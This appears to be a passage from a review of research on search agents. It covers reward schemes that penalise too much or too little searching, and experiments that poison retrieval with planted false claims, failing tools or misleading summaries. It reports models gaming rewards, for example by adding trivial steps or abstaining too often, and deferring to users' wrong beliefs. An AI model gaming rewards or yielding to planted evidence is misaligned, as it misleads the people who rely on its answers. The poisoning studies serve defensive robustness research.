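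Because the bonus depends on the share of good steps, the model can also raise it by adding good steps. One more in the trace above would lift the share from 3/4 to 4/5 and the reward from 1.30 to 1.32. The extra step could be a trivial but true remark, or even a redundant search that the memory test misses.

Wu and colleagues trained six combinations of model and algorithm with and without the bonus. In all six, the bonus raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.2 percentage points and reduced both over-search and under-search. The researchers measured accuracy by cover exact match, which accepts any answer containing the reference text. HiPRAG's step-by-step format explains little of the gain. A 7B Search-R1 scored 60.3% in its original format and 61.2% in HiPRAG's, while HiPRAG itself scored 67.2%.

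Scoring the steps took about 13% of the training time. Replacing the two proprietary judges with open 4B models lowered a 3B model's accuracy only slightly, from 64.1% to 63.4%, but raised its under-search rate from 38.1% to 42.4%. Errors in judging unsupported claims seem to matter more than errors in judging unnecessary searches.

Wu and colleagues also trained the 3B model with each half of the process reward alone. One half applies the bonus only to search steps, to discourage over-search, and the other only to steps without a search, to discourage under-search. The table gives accuracy pooled over all questions, as they report it, and as an unweighted average of the seven question sets.

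| Behavior that lowers the bonus | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, average of sets | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 52.1% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-search only | 63.3% | 55.9% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 55.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only over-search left accuracy about the same and made the model rely on false claims more often. Discouraging only under-search produced most of the improvement but slightly increased over-search. Wu and colleagues conclude that discouraging both works best. The full method, which does this, scored 0.8 points higher than discouraging under-search alone on the pooled figures, but 0.8 points lower on the plain average across test sets. Much of that reversal comes from Bamboogle, a small set on which the model trained only against under-search scored 40.8% and the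 full method 32.8%. Each version was trained only once, so the experiment doesn't settle which of the two is more accurate.

The 4.9% over-search rate in the second row may also be unreliable. The over-search rates for all seven question sets are identical to the full method's, which suggests a copying error. The two versions differ in accuracy and under-search rates.

Lowering the bonus's weight from 0.4 to 0.2 cut pooled accuracy to 59.6%, close to the result without any bonus, and raising it to 0.6 gave 62.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large bonus favors short, cautious plans, because differences among right answers then dominate training and the model becomes less likely to add a step that might correct a mistake.

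### Charging only for surplus searches

SAAS estimates what the model can do without searching while it trains. For each question, Tang and colleagues sample four rollouts without a search engine and four with one, then sort the question into one of three groups:

- If at least two rollouts without search are right, the question needs no search, and every search carries a charge.
- If none of those rollouts is right but at least one with search is, the question needs a search. The charge applies only to searches beyond *N*<sub>min</sub>, the fewest that any successful rollout used.
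- In all other cases the need is unclear, and there is no charge.

The reward for a rollout on a question that needs a search is

$$R=\mathrm{F1}-0.05\cdot\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{F1}=1]\cdot\max(0,\,N-N_{\min})$$

F1 is the word-overlap score. The bracketed term is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise, so wrong answers incur no search penalty. *N*<sub>min</sub> is 0 for a question that needs no search.

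Suppose the model tries four times to name the birthplace of the composer of *Hansel and Gretel* from memory and fails each time. Its four rollouts with search might then turn out as follows, with *N*<sub>min</sub> equal to 2.

| Searches | Answer | Charge | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Right | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 5 | Right | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
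| 1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.72 |

Training reinforces the shortest successful rollout most and discourages the one that stopped too early. If the reward depended only on the answer, the three correct rollouts would each have the same advantage, 0.58.

The search penalty has a much stronger effect when every rollout is correct. If the four rollouts had used 2, 2, 3 and 5 searches and all succeeded, their rewards would be 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.85. GRPO would turn these into advantages of 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. The rollout with 5 searches would get nearly the same negative advantage as the wrong answer in the table, although it was correct and the penalty reduced its reward by only 0.15.

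This can penalize useful checks. A rollout that finds Siegburg in two searches and makes a third to rule out the singer of the same name is penalized for the third, even if such checks sometimes prevent an error. *N*<sub>min</sub> can also be too low. If one rollout found only the composer's name and then guessed "Siegburg", *N*<sub>min</sub> would be 1, and rollouts that looked up the birthplace would be penalized for doing so.

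In the first group, a model that is right in two of four attempts may know the answer only half the time, yet the charge applies from its first search. This is less of a problem than it looks because the charge is small. If one search would raise the model's chance of being right from 50% to 90%, the expected reward is 0.50 for answering from memory and 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, for searching, so searching is still the better choice.

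SAAS also delays the search penalty until a first stage of training, which rewards only answers, stops improving the model's validation score. Without this stage, a 3B model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, and its average number of searches from 1.13 to 0.95. Another version, which labelled questions as needing a search or not once, before training, scored 42.8% with 1.07 searches. Requiring one, three or four right answers from memory instead of two also lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, with little change in the number of searches. These differences suggest that accuracy depends on which searches the model drops as well as how many, though some of them could be chance differences between runs.

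Tang and colleagues describe the full method as reducing search without compromising accuracy. Their comparison with answer-only GRPO, at 7B, supports this for single-fact questions but not for most of the multi-hop sets:

| Question set | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, answer-only | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.9% | 74.0% | 2.26 | 0.56 |
| PopQA | 48.0% | 47.4% | 2.40 | 1.01 |
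| Natural Questions | 48.3% | 47.8% | 2.32 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 57.6% | 53.6% | 3.02 | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2% | 45.9% | 3.86 | 1.18 |
| MuSiQue | 25.3% | 22.6% | 3.63 | 1.30 |
| Bamboogle | 48.8% | 49.6% | 3.10 | 1.02 |

Accuracy fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points on the three large multi-hop sets, where questions require at least two facts but the model now averaged little more than one search. Some of the eliminated searches were therefore useful. On HotpotQA the model lost 4.0 points but made about two fewer searches per question, which is a good trade if avoiding one search is worth more than about 2% of a right answer. Over all seven sets, the threshold is about 0.8%.

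### Other ways to score a search

AutoSearch has the model give a provisional answer after every search. The number of searches made by the first correct provisional answer is *t*<sub>c</sub>. Each search up to that point earns 0.4/*t*<sub>c</sub> − 0.05, ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, and each later search loses 0.1. If two searches were needed, they earn 0.15 each, or 0.30 in total, whereas if one was enough, it earns 0.35. When no provisional answer is correct, each search earns 0.025, which encourages the model to keep searching. A separate term rewards any search that brings the provisional answer closer to the reference answer.

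AutoSearch scores each search separately, whereas SAAS penalises the whole rollout. Removing the efficiency reward from a 3B model's training raised the average number of searches from 1.36 to 3.28 and lowered exact match from 44.3% to 43.3%. Without the reward, the model made between 3.2 and 3.4 searches on every question set, easy or hard, so many of its searches were unnecessary. Like SAAS, AutoSearch can count a lucky provisional answer as a sign that the evidence is sufficient.

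StepSearch also scores individual searches. According to Sun and colleagues, it rewards new information and penalizes redundancy. This discourages repetition but doesn't account for whether the model already knew the answer. R1-Searcher++ does, by rewarding the model for using its internal knowledge. It also stores retrieved content so that the model need not look it up again. Another method compares the number of tool calls in a rollout with an estimate of the optimal number. SAAS's *N*<sub>min</sub> serves a similar purpose, but SAAS estimates separately whether the question needs a search at all. Tang and colleagues group SEM with these methods, which build efficiency into the reward so that the model learns to search sparingly. Wu and colleagues warn in *HiPRAG* that penalties based on length or the number of searches can teach a model to avoid searching even when it needs to.

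*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) values searches by the facts they turn up. Its agent writes each useful finding into a list, and software groups equivalent facts from different rollouts of the same question. The utility of a fact is

$$V=\frac{S+\epsilon}{n+2\epsilon}-\bar R$$

where *n* is the number of rollouts that recorded the fact, *S* is how many of those answered correctly, and R̄ is the success rate of the whole group. The constant ε keeps a single lucky rollout from counting too much.

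Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and ε is 1. Five rollouts, including all four correct ones, record that the composer Humperdinck was born in Siegburg, so that fact is worth 5/7 − 0.5, or about 0.21. Three incorrect rollouts record that he was born in Madras, so that fact is worth 1/5 − 0.5, or −0.30. The agent receives this value as a reward or penalty when it first records the fact, and part of it goes to the search that found the fact. Recording the same fact again earns nothing, and repeated searches are penalised separately. A 7B model trained this way averaged 51.2% exact match over seven question sets, 3.2 points above the strongest baseline.

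Unlike ordinary GRPO, this method can separate decisive searches from pointless ones. But the utilities are only correlations within a small group, so a harmless fact that happens to appear in successful rollouts also gains value. The method also sets the final reward to 0 if the agent answers before recording any evidence, even if the answer is right, so the agent cannot learn that it can answer some questions from memory.

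### Disagreements between the comparisons

The most informative experiments train the same kind of model with and without a search reward. AutoSearch removes only the efficiency reward in its comparison.

| Method | Model | Accuracy without and with | Searches without and with | How accuracy was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-GRPO | 3B | 30.9%, 34.4% | Not given | Exact match |
| HiPRAG | 3B | 59.3%, 64.1% | 2.45, 1.75 | Cover exact match |
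| SAAS | 3B | 46.5%, 45.8% | 2.26, 1.13 | GPT-4 as judge |
| SAAS | 7B | 50.2%, 48.7% | 2.94, 0.97 | GPT-4 as judge |
| AutoSearch | 3B | 43.3%, 44.3% | 3.28, 1.36 | Exact match |

HiPRAG compares its search counts with those of Search-R1. The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each team scored answers differently and the AutoSearch tests leave out MuSiQue.

Three teams tested HiPRAG and Search-R1 side by side, and their results differ on which searches more. The table gives average searches per question for the instruct models.

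| Who ran the test | Model | Search-R1 | HiPRAG | The team's other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3B | 2.45 | 1.75 | β-GRPO, 1.95 |
| Tang and colleagues | 3B | 1.47 | 1.89 | SAAS, 1.13 |
| Sun and colleagues | 3B | 1.91 | 1.49 | AutoSearch, 1.36 |
| Tang and colleagues | 7B | 1.25 | 2.19 | SAAS, 0.97 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7B | 2.24 | 1.39 | AutoSearch, 1.27 |

AutoSearch started from base models. Wu and colleagues report an average of 2.15 for β-GRPO, but their figures for the seven question sets average 1.95. HiPRAG's saving over β-GRPO is therefore about 10%, not the 19% they give.

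At 3B, the three results for HiPRAG differ by at most 0.4 searches, while those for Search-R1 differ by as much as one. The name Search-R1 covers several models, trained with PPO or GRPO and with or without a format reward, so the teams may have tested different ones. At 7B, the two methods swap places. Leaving MuSiQue out of Tang and colleagues' averages gives 2.14 searches for HiPRAG and 1.23 for Search-R1, almost the same as before, so the choice of questions isn't the reason. Different prompts or search limits could be. Whether HiPRAG makes fewer searches than Search-R1 will remain unsettled until someone runs the same saved models under the same conditions.

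The accuracy figures conflict even more. The 3B instruct version of HiPRAG scores 64.1% in its developers' tests, 43.6% in Tang and colleagues' and 7.9% in Sun and colleagues'. Much of the drop to 7.9% comes from the form of the answers. HiPRAG trains with cover exact match, which allows full sentences, but Sun and colleagues use exact match. In one of their examples, HiPRAG correctly answers that yes, both universities are public, but scores 0 because the reference answer is just "Yes". Their efficiency measure divides exact match by the number of searches, so it also understates HiPRAG's efficiency. Cover exact match can overstate accuracy, because it accepts an answer that lists several candidates if one is right.

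Tang and colleagues' comparison of SAAS with HiPRAG avoids this problem because GPT-4 judged both. At 7B, SAAS made less than half as many searches (0.97 against 2.19) and was 1.1 points less accurate (48.7% against 49.8%). At 3B, it was 2.2 points more accurate with 40% fewer searches. SAAS's lower accuracy at 7B comes mainly from Natural Questions, where it scored 47.8% and HiPRAG scored 56.0%. Answer-only GRPO made more searches than HiPRAG and scored only 48.3% on that set, so making fewer searches probably doesn't explain SAAS's lower score.

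### Knowing when memory is enough

A model that had only learned to search less would skip searches whether or not it knew the answer. TriviaQA allows a rough test of this for SAAS. The 7B model averaged 0.56 searches per question, so it must have answered at least 44% of the questions without searching. The untrained model was right on 55.7% from memory, and the answer-only model, which searched on nearly every question, on 73.9%. If SAAS had skipped searches at random, its accuracy should have been about

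$$0.56\times73.9\%+0.44\times55.7\%\approx66\%$$

It actually scored 74.0%, so the model seems to have skipped searches mostly where it didn't need them. Better recall may account for some of the gap, because the rollouts without a search engine also train the model to answer from memory.

Tang and colleagues measured this selectivity more directly, as the share of memory-answerable questions on which a model still searched. For the 7B models, the share was 100% with answer-only GRPO and with HiPRAG, 99.9% with StepSearch and 45.9% with SAAS. HiPRAG's result is surprising because its reward tests the model's memory at every search. But a model that always searches never produces the answers from memory that the bonus would favor. In tests by HiPRAG's developers, the 3B model averaged 1.01 or 1.02 searches on each of the three single-fact sets, which also looks like a habit of searching once.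 AutoSearch, whose reward compares one search with two or more but never with none, averaged between 1.03 and 1.09 on the same sets.

Most of the improvement in deciding whether to start searching may come from showing the model that it can succeed without a search, rather than from penalising searches. Tang and colleagues tested a simpler baseline with no search penalty. They generated one attempt with search and one without for each training question, kept the correct ones, and trained a 7B model to imitate them. The model searched on only 52.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, not far above SAAS's 45.9%. SAAS still has advantages, because the baseline was less accurate, at 45.7%, and averaged 1.56 searches.

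This skill was limited on multi-hop questions. SAAS still searched on 78% of the MuSiQue questions it could answer from memory, although it made nearly two thirds fewer searches and its accuracy dropped. Here it seems to have learned mainly to search less, rather than when to search. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the model skipped searching on questions it could not answer from memory. Comparing that figure with the 45.9% would show whether the model can tell when it needs to search or is just less likely to search on any question.

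## Experiments that change what the search returns

Researchers can alter search results to find out what a model's decisions about searching depend on. They fill the results with useless text, plant a false claim or delete the page that settles the question, then compare how the model behaves with the altered and original results.

### A search tool that stops working

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop using a search tool that has failed. Each HotpotQA question came with its own ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, each of which could search the paragraphs, look for a keyword or give an answer. To simulate a failure, the software replaced a result with a paragraph from another question. Depending on the run, the tool always worked, always failed, recovered after one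 to three failures, or failed from the third result onward.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question could not affect the original search. All the agents whose judgments they recorded called failed results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. The table shows how often an unaided agent answered after five useless results in a row. Success is the share of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds of run.

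| Agent | Answered after five useless results | Success, unaided | Success when forced to answer after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Search-R1 | 29 of 165 | 40.3% | 42.7% |

A seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was the only one whose decisions to stop, when made without help, partly followed the evidence. It still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where it reached five useless results.

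The models would often have done better to answer than to continue. When the software left answering as the only action, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of its 284 questions right. The three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered at that point and at most 7% of the time if they continued.

The original prompt did not mention the budget or say that a missing answer counts as wrong, so the models may have had no reason to think further searching was risky. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several additions to the prompt.

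| Added to the prompt | Effect on stopping |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, regardless of the evidence; the other two small models hardly changed |
| The budget, with a countdown | The small models mostly answered on their last action |
| The budget and a price of 0.05 per call, with 1 for a right answer | The small models still waited for the last action; Qwen3-32B stopped partly on the evidence |
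| An instruction to answer after five useless results in a row | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it |
| A running count of useless results | The small models did not stop because of the count |

When Qwen3-8B was allowed to use its memory, it gave up on tools that were about to recover. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result. The price had a similar effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

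Stating the budget raised success about as much as forcing an answer, and more for Qwen2.5-7B. But when the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the small models with a countdown waited until the sixteenth action to answer. They made about twice as many calls to a failing tool, with no gain in success.

To separate stopping on the evidence from stopping on time, Zhang and colleagues compare different histories at the same step:

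$$\Delta=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{all results useless})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

If an agent answers 10% of the time in both cases, Δ is 0, because the run of useless results made no difference. Without help, the four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. But when the researchers estimated the effects of useful and useless results separately, each further useless result still lowered the small models' chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points.

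Search-R1 both under-searched and over-searched. When every result failed, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used up its search budget on 45%. A longer run of failures did not make it more likely to answer. The experiment doesn't show that it detected the failures and ignored them, because it also labelled 89% of genuine results useless.

Forcing an answer helped partly because some attempts would otherwise have ended without one. For the three small models, Zhang and colleagues also forced answers using random "useless" signals that occurred as often as the real ones. This produced part of the improvement. The rest, about a quarter to four fifths of the total improvement depending on the model, came from forcing the answer at the right time.

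The rule of five also suits these tests, in which the tool recovers after at most three failures or not at all. When the researchers made the tool recover after five failures, the rule lowered success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 points for Qwen3-32B. The right number of failures to tolerate depends on how often a source recovers, which an agent on the web would have to estimate.

### Eight copies of a false claim

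Useless results don't give the model a false answer to believe. The problem is harder when several pages repeat the same false claim and only one page could correct it. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) creates this situation for 1,114 multi-hop questions, with searches over 21 million Wikipedia passages. For the *Hansel and Gretel* question, this would mean adding eight differently worded pages that state, without support, that the composer Humperdinck was born in Cologne, while keeping the original page that gives Siegburg.

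Yang and colleagues measure deference, the share of questions an agent answered correctly on the clean collection but now answers with the planted claim. With eight copies planted, deference ranged from 58% to 73% across base models from 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven released search agents. Model size offered little protection, with deference at 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 63% for the 32B version in the main comparison. Search-R1's deference was 66%, but it used its original prompt while the other models' prompts allowed them to abstain, so training may not explain the whole difference.

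The researchers then repeated the test with copies of the true answer, changing only the answer in the text. Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.89 with copies of a false answer and to 1.91 with copies of the true one. The model seems to stop when a passage states an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The copies also kept the original source out of the results. The table covers questions each agent could answer on the clean collection. "Trained on answers" is a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with an exact-match reward, and "trained with a penalty" is one that also lost points for wrong answers.

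| Agent | Found the source, one copy | Found the source, eight copies | Deference with eight copies, source found | Deference with eight copies, source not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 52.6% | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained on answers | 72.0% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Trained with a penalty | 65.4% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

Once an agent had found the source, eight copies of the false claim misled it about as often as one did. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at acquiring evidence, not weighing it. But agents that found the source still repeated the false claim on a quarter to a third of these questions. Whether an agent found the source also depended on its own searches, so the source may have been easier to find and understand on the questions where it did.

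Crowding is severe under these test conditions. Each query returns three passages, so the agent sees at most twelve over four searches. Eight copies could fill the first two result lists and most of the third.

### Training agents to look past the copies

Yang and colleagues' remedy, also called EchoSpec, trains agents on altered collections with known correct responses. Some collections contain extra copies of the original source, of a true claim or of a false claim. In others, the researchers change the answer given in the source, and the new answer becomes the correct one. They also delete the source from some collections, and the agent should then abstain.

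Training has two stages. First, a 32B model receives a hint listing the articles that lead to the source, and searches past the copies to reach it. The researchers keep the successful traces, remove the hint and train the agent to imitate them. Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{right answer with the source found, or abstaining when it is deleted}\\0.25 & \text{right answer without finding the source}\\0 & \text{abstaining when the source is available}\\-0.1 & \text{any other response}\end{cases}$$

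The agent gets a separate bonus for finding the source and the articles leading to it, regardless of its answer. With these values, the rule for abstaining makes answering worthwhile when the agent's confidence is above about 9% if it has found the source, or 29% if it hasn't.

Ordinary GRPO would defeat part of this design because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the size of a penalty, as it does with a penalty per search. If three rollouts abstain on an answerable question and three answer wrongly, their advantages are 1 and −1 respectively, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 10. As a result, in one run with a penalty of 0.1, the model learned to abstain on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. EchoSpec omits the division, so with the same penalty the advantages would be 0.05 and −0.05.

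The table compares 7B agents over all the test questions. The filter, TrustRAG, removes clusters of similar passages from an untrained model's search results.

| Agent | Deference, eight copies | Found the source, eight copies | Accuracy, eight copies | Abstained when the source was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Untrained, with filter | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
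| Search-R1 | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Trained on answers | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Trained with a penalty | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

Deference alone is a poor measure of success, because an agent can avoid the planted claim by abstaining or by making a different mistake. The filter reduced deference more than EchoSpec did, but with the filter the agent found the source less than half as often and gave fewer right answers. EchoSpec's accuracy was 16.7%, compared with about 27% on the clean collection, where these questions were already difficult.

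Penalizing wrong answers did little to help agents look past the copies, presumably because untrained agents rarely do so and reinforcement learning therefore has few good attempts to build on. Imitation alone lowered deference to 47.2%, and adding the second stage lowered it to 28.9%. Making an agent search longer is not enough either. When Search-R1 was forced to take at least three turns, it averaged 3.18 searches and its deference was still 55.5%.

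EchoSpec still missed the source on about three quarters of questions. It was also weak at recognizing missing evidence, abstaining on 37.6% of questions when the source had been deleted, compared with 27.8% when it was intact. Deference was 19.0% on copies written by Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the training copies, but 38.8% on copies written by Phi-4, a model not used in training. The two tests used different questions, but the gap suggests that some of EchoSpec's resistance depends on familiar wording.

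### One false summary among true records

A false claim can mislead a model without being repeated. *DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 100 tasks whose correct answers follow from several records but that no single record states. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two sets of records lead to Brindle Components. The researchers then add one short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

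This one document lowered the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96.3% to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. The models gave the planted answer to most of the questions they newly got wrong, so the document did more than distract them.

GPT-5.4 also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of supporting records on 16 tasks instead of 45. Poorer retrieval can explain only part of the drop in correct answers, because the model had answered about 80 tasks correctly on the clean collection, many of them without a complete set. In two traces that the researchers examined closely, it repeated the false answer after retrieving records that contradicted it.

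Nie and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks GPT-5.4 got right with the false document in the collection or in its context.

| Change | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Official audit report instead of trade review | 12 |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| Anonymous forum post instead of trade review | 35 |
| True report stating the answer, replacing one set of records | 63 |
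| Instructions to check summaries against records | 64 and 67, for two versions |
| All the true records placed in the model's context | 91 |

The last row supports the idea that agents fail mainly at gathering evidence. It supports this more strongly than EchoSpec's comparison does because the researchers supplied the records, so the result doesn't depend on which tasks the model found easy to search. The most effective instructions had an advantage because they told the model to distrust exactly the kind of document the researchers had planted.

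Nie and colleagues also show mathematically why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose an agent needs *m* more successful searches to disprove a claim, and before each one it has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting the claim. Even if every search succeeds and the agent always acts on the disproof, it gives the false answer with probability

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each search and needs five searches, it has a 67% chance of stopping too early. A larger budget doesn't change this, because the agent stops before using it.

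### Noisy results and missing answers

Xie and colleagues gave six models the same questions with a current copy of Wikipedia and with a noisy web collection that excluded Wikipedia. With the noisy collection, the models used 3.6 times as many tokens per correct response, up from about 730 to 2,610, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. Xie and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to more searching, but token counts alone do not show how many searches the noise added.

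They also examined the documents the models had retrieved for unanswerable questions. A negative document indicates that a question has no answer, for example by contradicting its premise. A positive document is misleading because it seems to support an answer.

| Documents retrieved | Correct abstention, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16% to 20% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36% to 57% |
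| More negative than positive | 72% to 84% |
| Only negative | 89% to 99% |

Negative documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for these questions. This comparison doesn't show that the documents caused the abstention, since people may be more likely to write about a false premise when the error is obvious. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial negative documents for each question, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suspect that the added documents ranked too low to reach the models often, so the small gain doesn't show that models ignore negative evidence.

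A small change to a query can also produce worse results. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) added, removed or replaced one word in an agent's first query and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The loss was 8.57 percentage points greater for Search-R1 than for their own 7B agent, RE-Searcher. Chance probably contributed to both losses, because even with unchanged queries, RE-Searcher answered 8.7% of questions correctly in only one of two runs, as did Search-R1 for nearly 12%.

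Fu and colleagues' RE-Searcher states a goal before each search and then judges whether the results meet it. GPT-4o mini checks these judgments during training, and each correct one adds 0.1 to the reward. Without this reward, the judgments were right only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have recorded near-perfect judgments because off-topic paragraphs are easy to recognize. A drawback of RE-Searcher's reward is that it adds up over searches, so an agent can gain by making more of them.

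### Replaying a model's own mistake

Misleading evidence can also come from earlier in a conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had models answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory and collected the wrong answers. They then showed each wrong answer to the model that gave it, either as its own earlier reply or as the user's belief, and controlled how much of the correct evidence the model received.

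Retrieving more evidence did not noticeably improve accuracy. When each search returned 20 results instead of 5, the share of answer-containing documents that two agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points.

Agents also often failed to open documents they had found. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents saw only its title and a preview unless they opened it. Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, opened a page with the decisive evidence in 38% of attempts when the wrong answer was not in the conversation and in 46% when it was. Qwen3.5 did so in 40% of attempts without the wrong answer and 36% with it.

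To test whether models use evidence they already have, the researchers gave four models passages containing the answer, without a search tool. A confident statement of the earlier wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2% to 57.2% but changed the other models' accuracy by at most two points. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b. Nemotron mostly repeated the wrong answer, but gpt-oss-120b abstained more often than it agreed.

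In one test, Nemotron had the decisive passage in its context from the start and could also search. In 19 of 51 attempts, it used all 20 rounds of searching and then returned no answer, even when prompted for one. It answered correctly in 21 attempts. Without a search tool, it had answered correctly in 93 of 104 trials with the same passages and questions. The tests differed in other settings too, but the gap suggests that over-search can prevent a model from giving an answer it is capable of giving.

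Qwen3.5 completed this task much more reliably, with 44 correct answers in 50 attempts. Compared with an irrelevant passage, the decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. These percentages are rough because the search tests cover only 25 or 26 selected questions per model. The scorer also rejected some of Nemotron's answers because they were in bold type. Accepting them would raise its total from 21 to 25 but would not change the main result.

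### Whether a cited passage was the one used

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a citation shows which search result an answer came from. They gave models five passages and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked the question again.

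In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The planted words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of the model's claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth based on web text. The model had not cited the altered passage in the original context, which differed only by those words, so adding them caused these changes.

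Search-R1 and ReSearch, both trained from this model, had about the same rates. A third trained agent, R-Search, was 3 points worse on the web set. The test could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement from training but not a small one. This result is consistent with training on an answer-only reward, which doesn't reward a model for citing the passage it used.

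Khan and Bhuyan interpret a moved citation as evidence that the model writes its answer first and then looks for a matching passage. They acknowledge that the model may instead have been following its instructions, which said to answer from the passages, since the changed cartoon summary did contain words from the answer. The test shows that citations are sensitive to wording, but because the agents could not search, it doesn't show how often Search-R1 would cite the wrong source after choosing its own queries.

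### Planted evidence and ordinary search

If Search-R1 answers correctly after one search, researchers cannot tell from its trace whether it would have stopped just as soon for a false answer. If a trace ends on the eighth action, they cannot tell whether the agent had seen enough evidence or had run out of budget. They can test the first by swapping the answer in copies of the retrieved documents, and the second by doubling the budget. Planting a document also changes the ranking of other results and the agent's next query, so researchers can attribute the overall effect to the planted document but are less certain about the steps in between.

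The planted search results are also simpler than real ones usually are. Nie and colleagues' false summary is the only document that states an answer directly, whereas a real collection might also contain a correct summary. Zhang and colleagues' failed results usually have nothing to do with the question. When the researchers used related paragraphs instead, agents recognized them as useless less consistently, in 76% to 97% of cases. After five such results, the unaided agents still gave an answer on at most 23% of questions, so the gap between recognizing useless results and stopping the search does not depend on the results being obviously irrelevant.

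None of these experiments measured how often real searches return repeated false claims, misleading summaries or nothing useful for several queries in a row, so their rates are not estimates of how often agents go wrong on the web.
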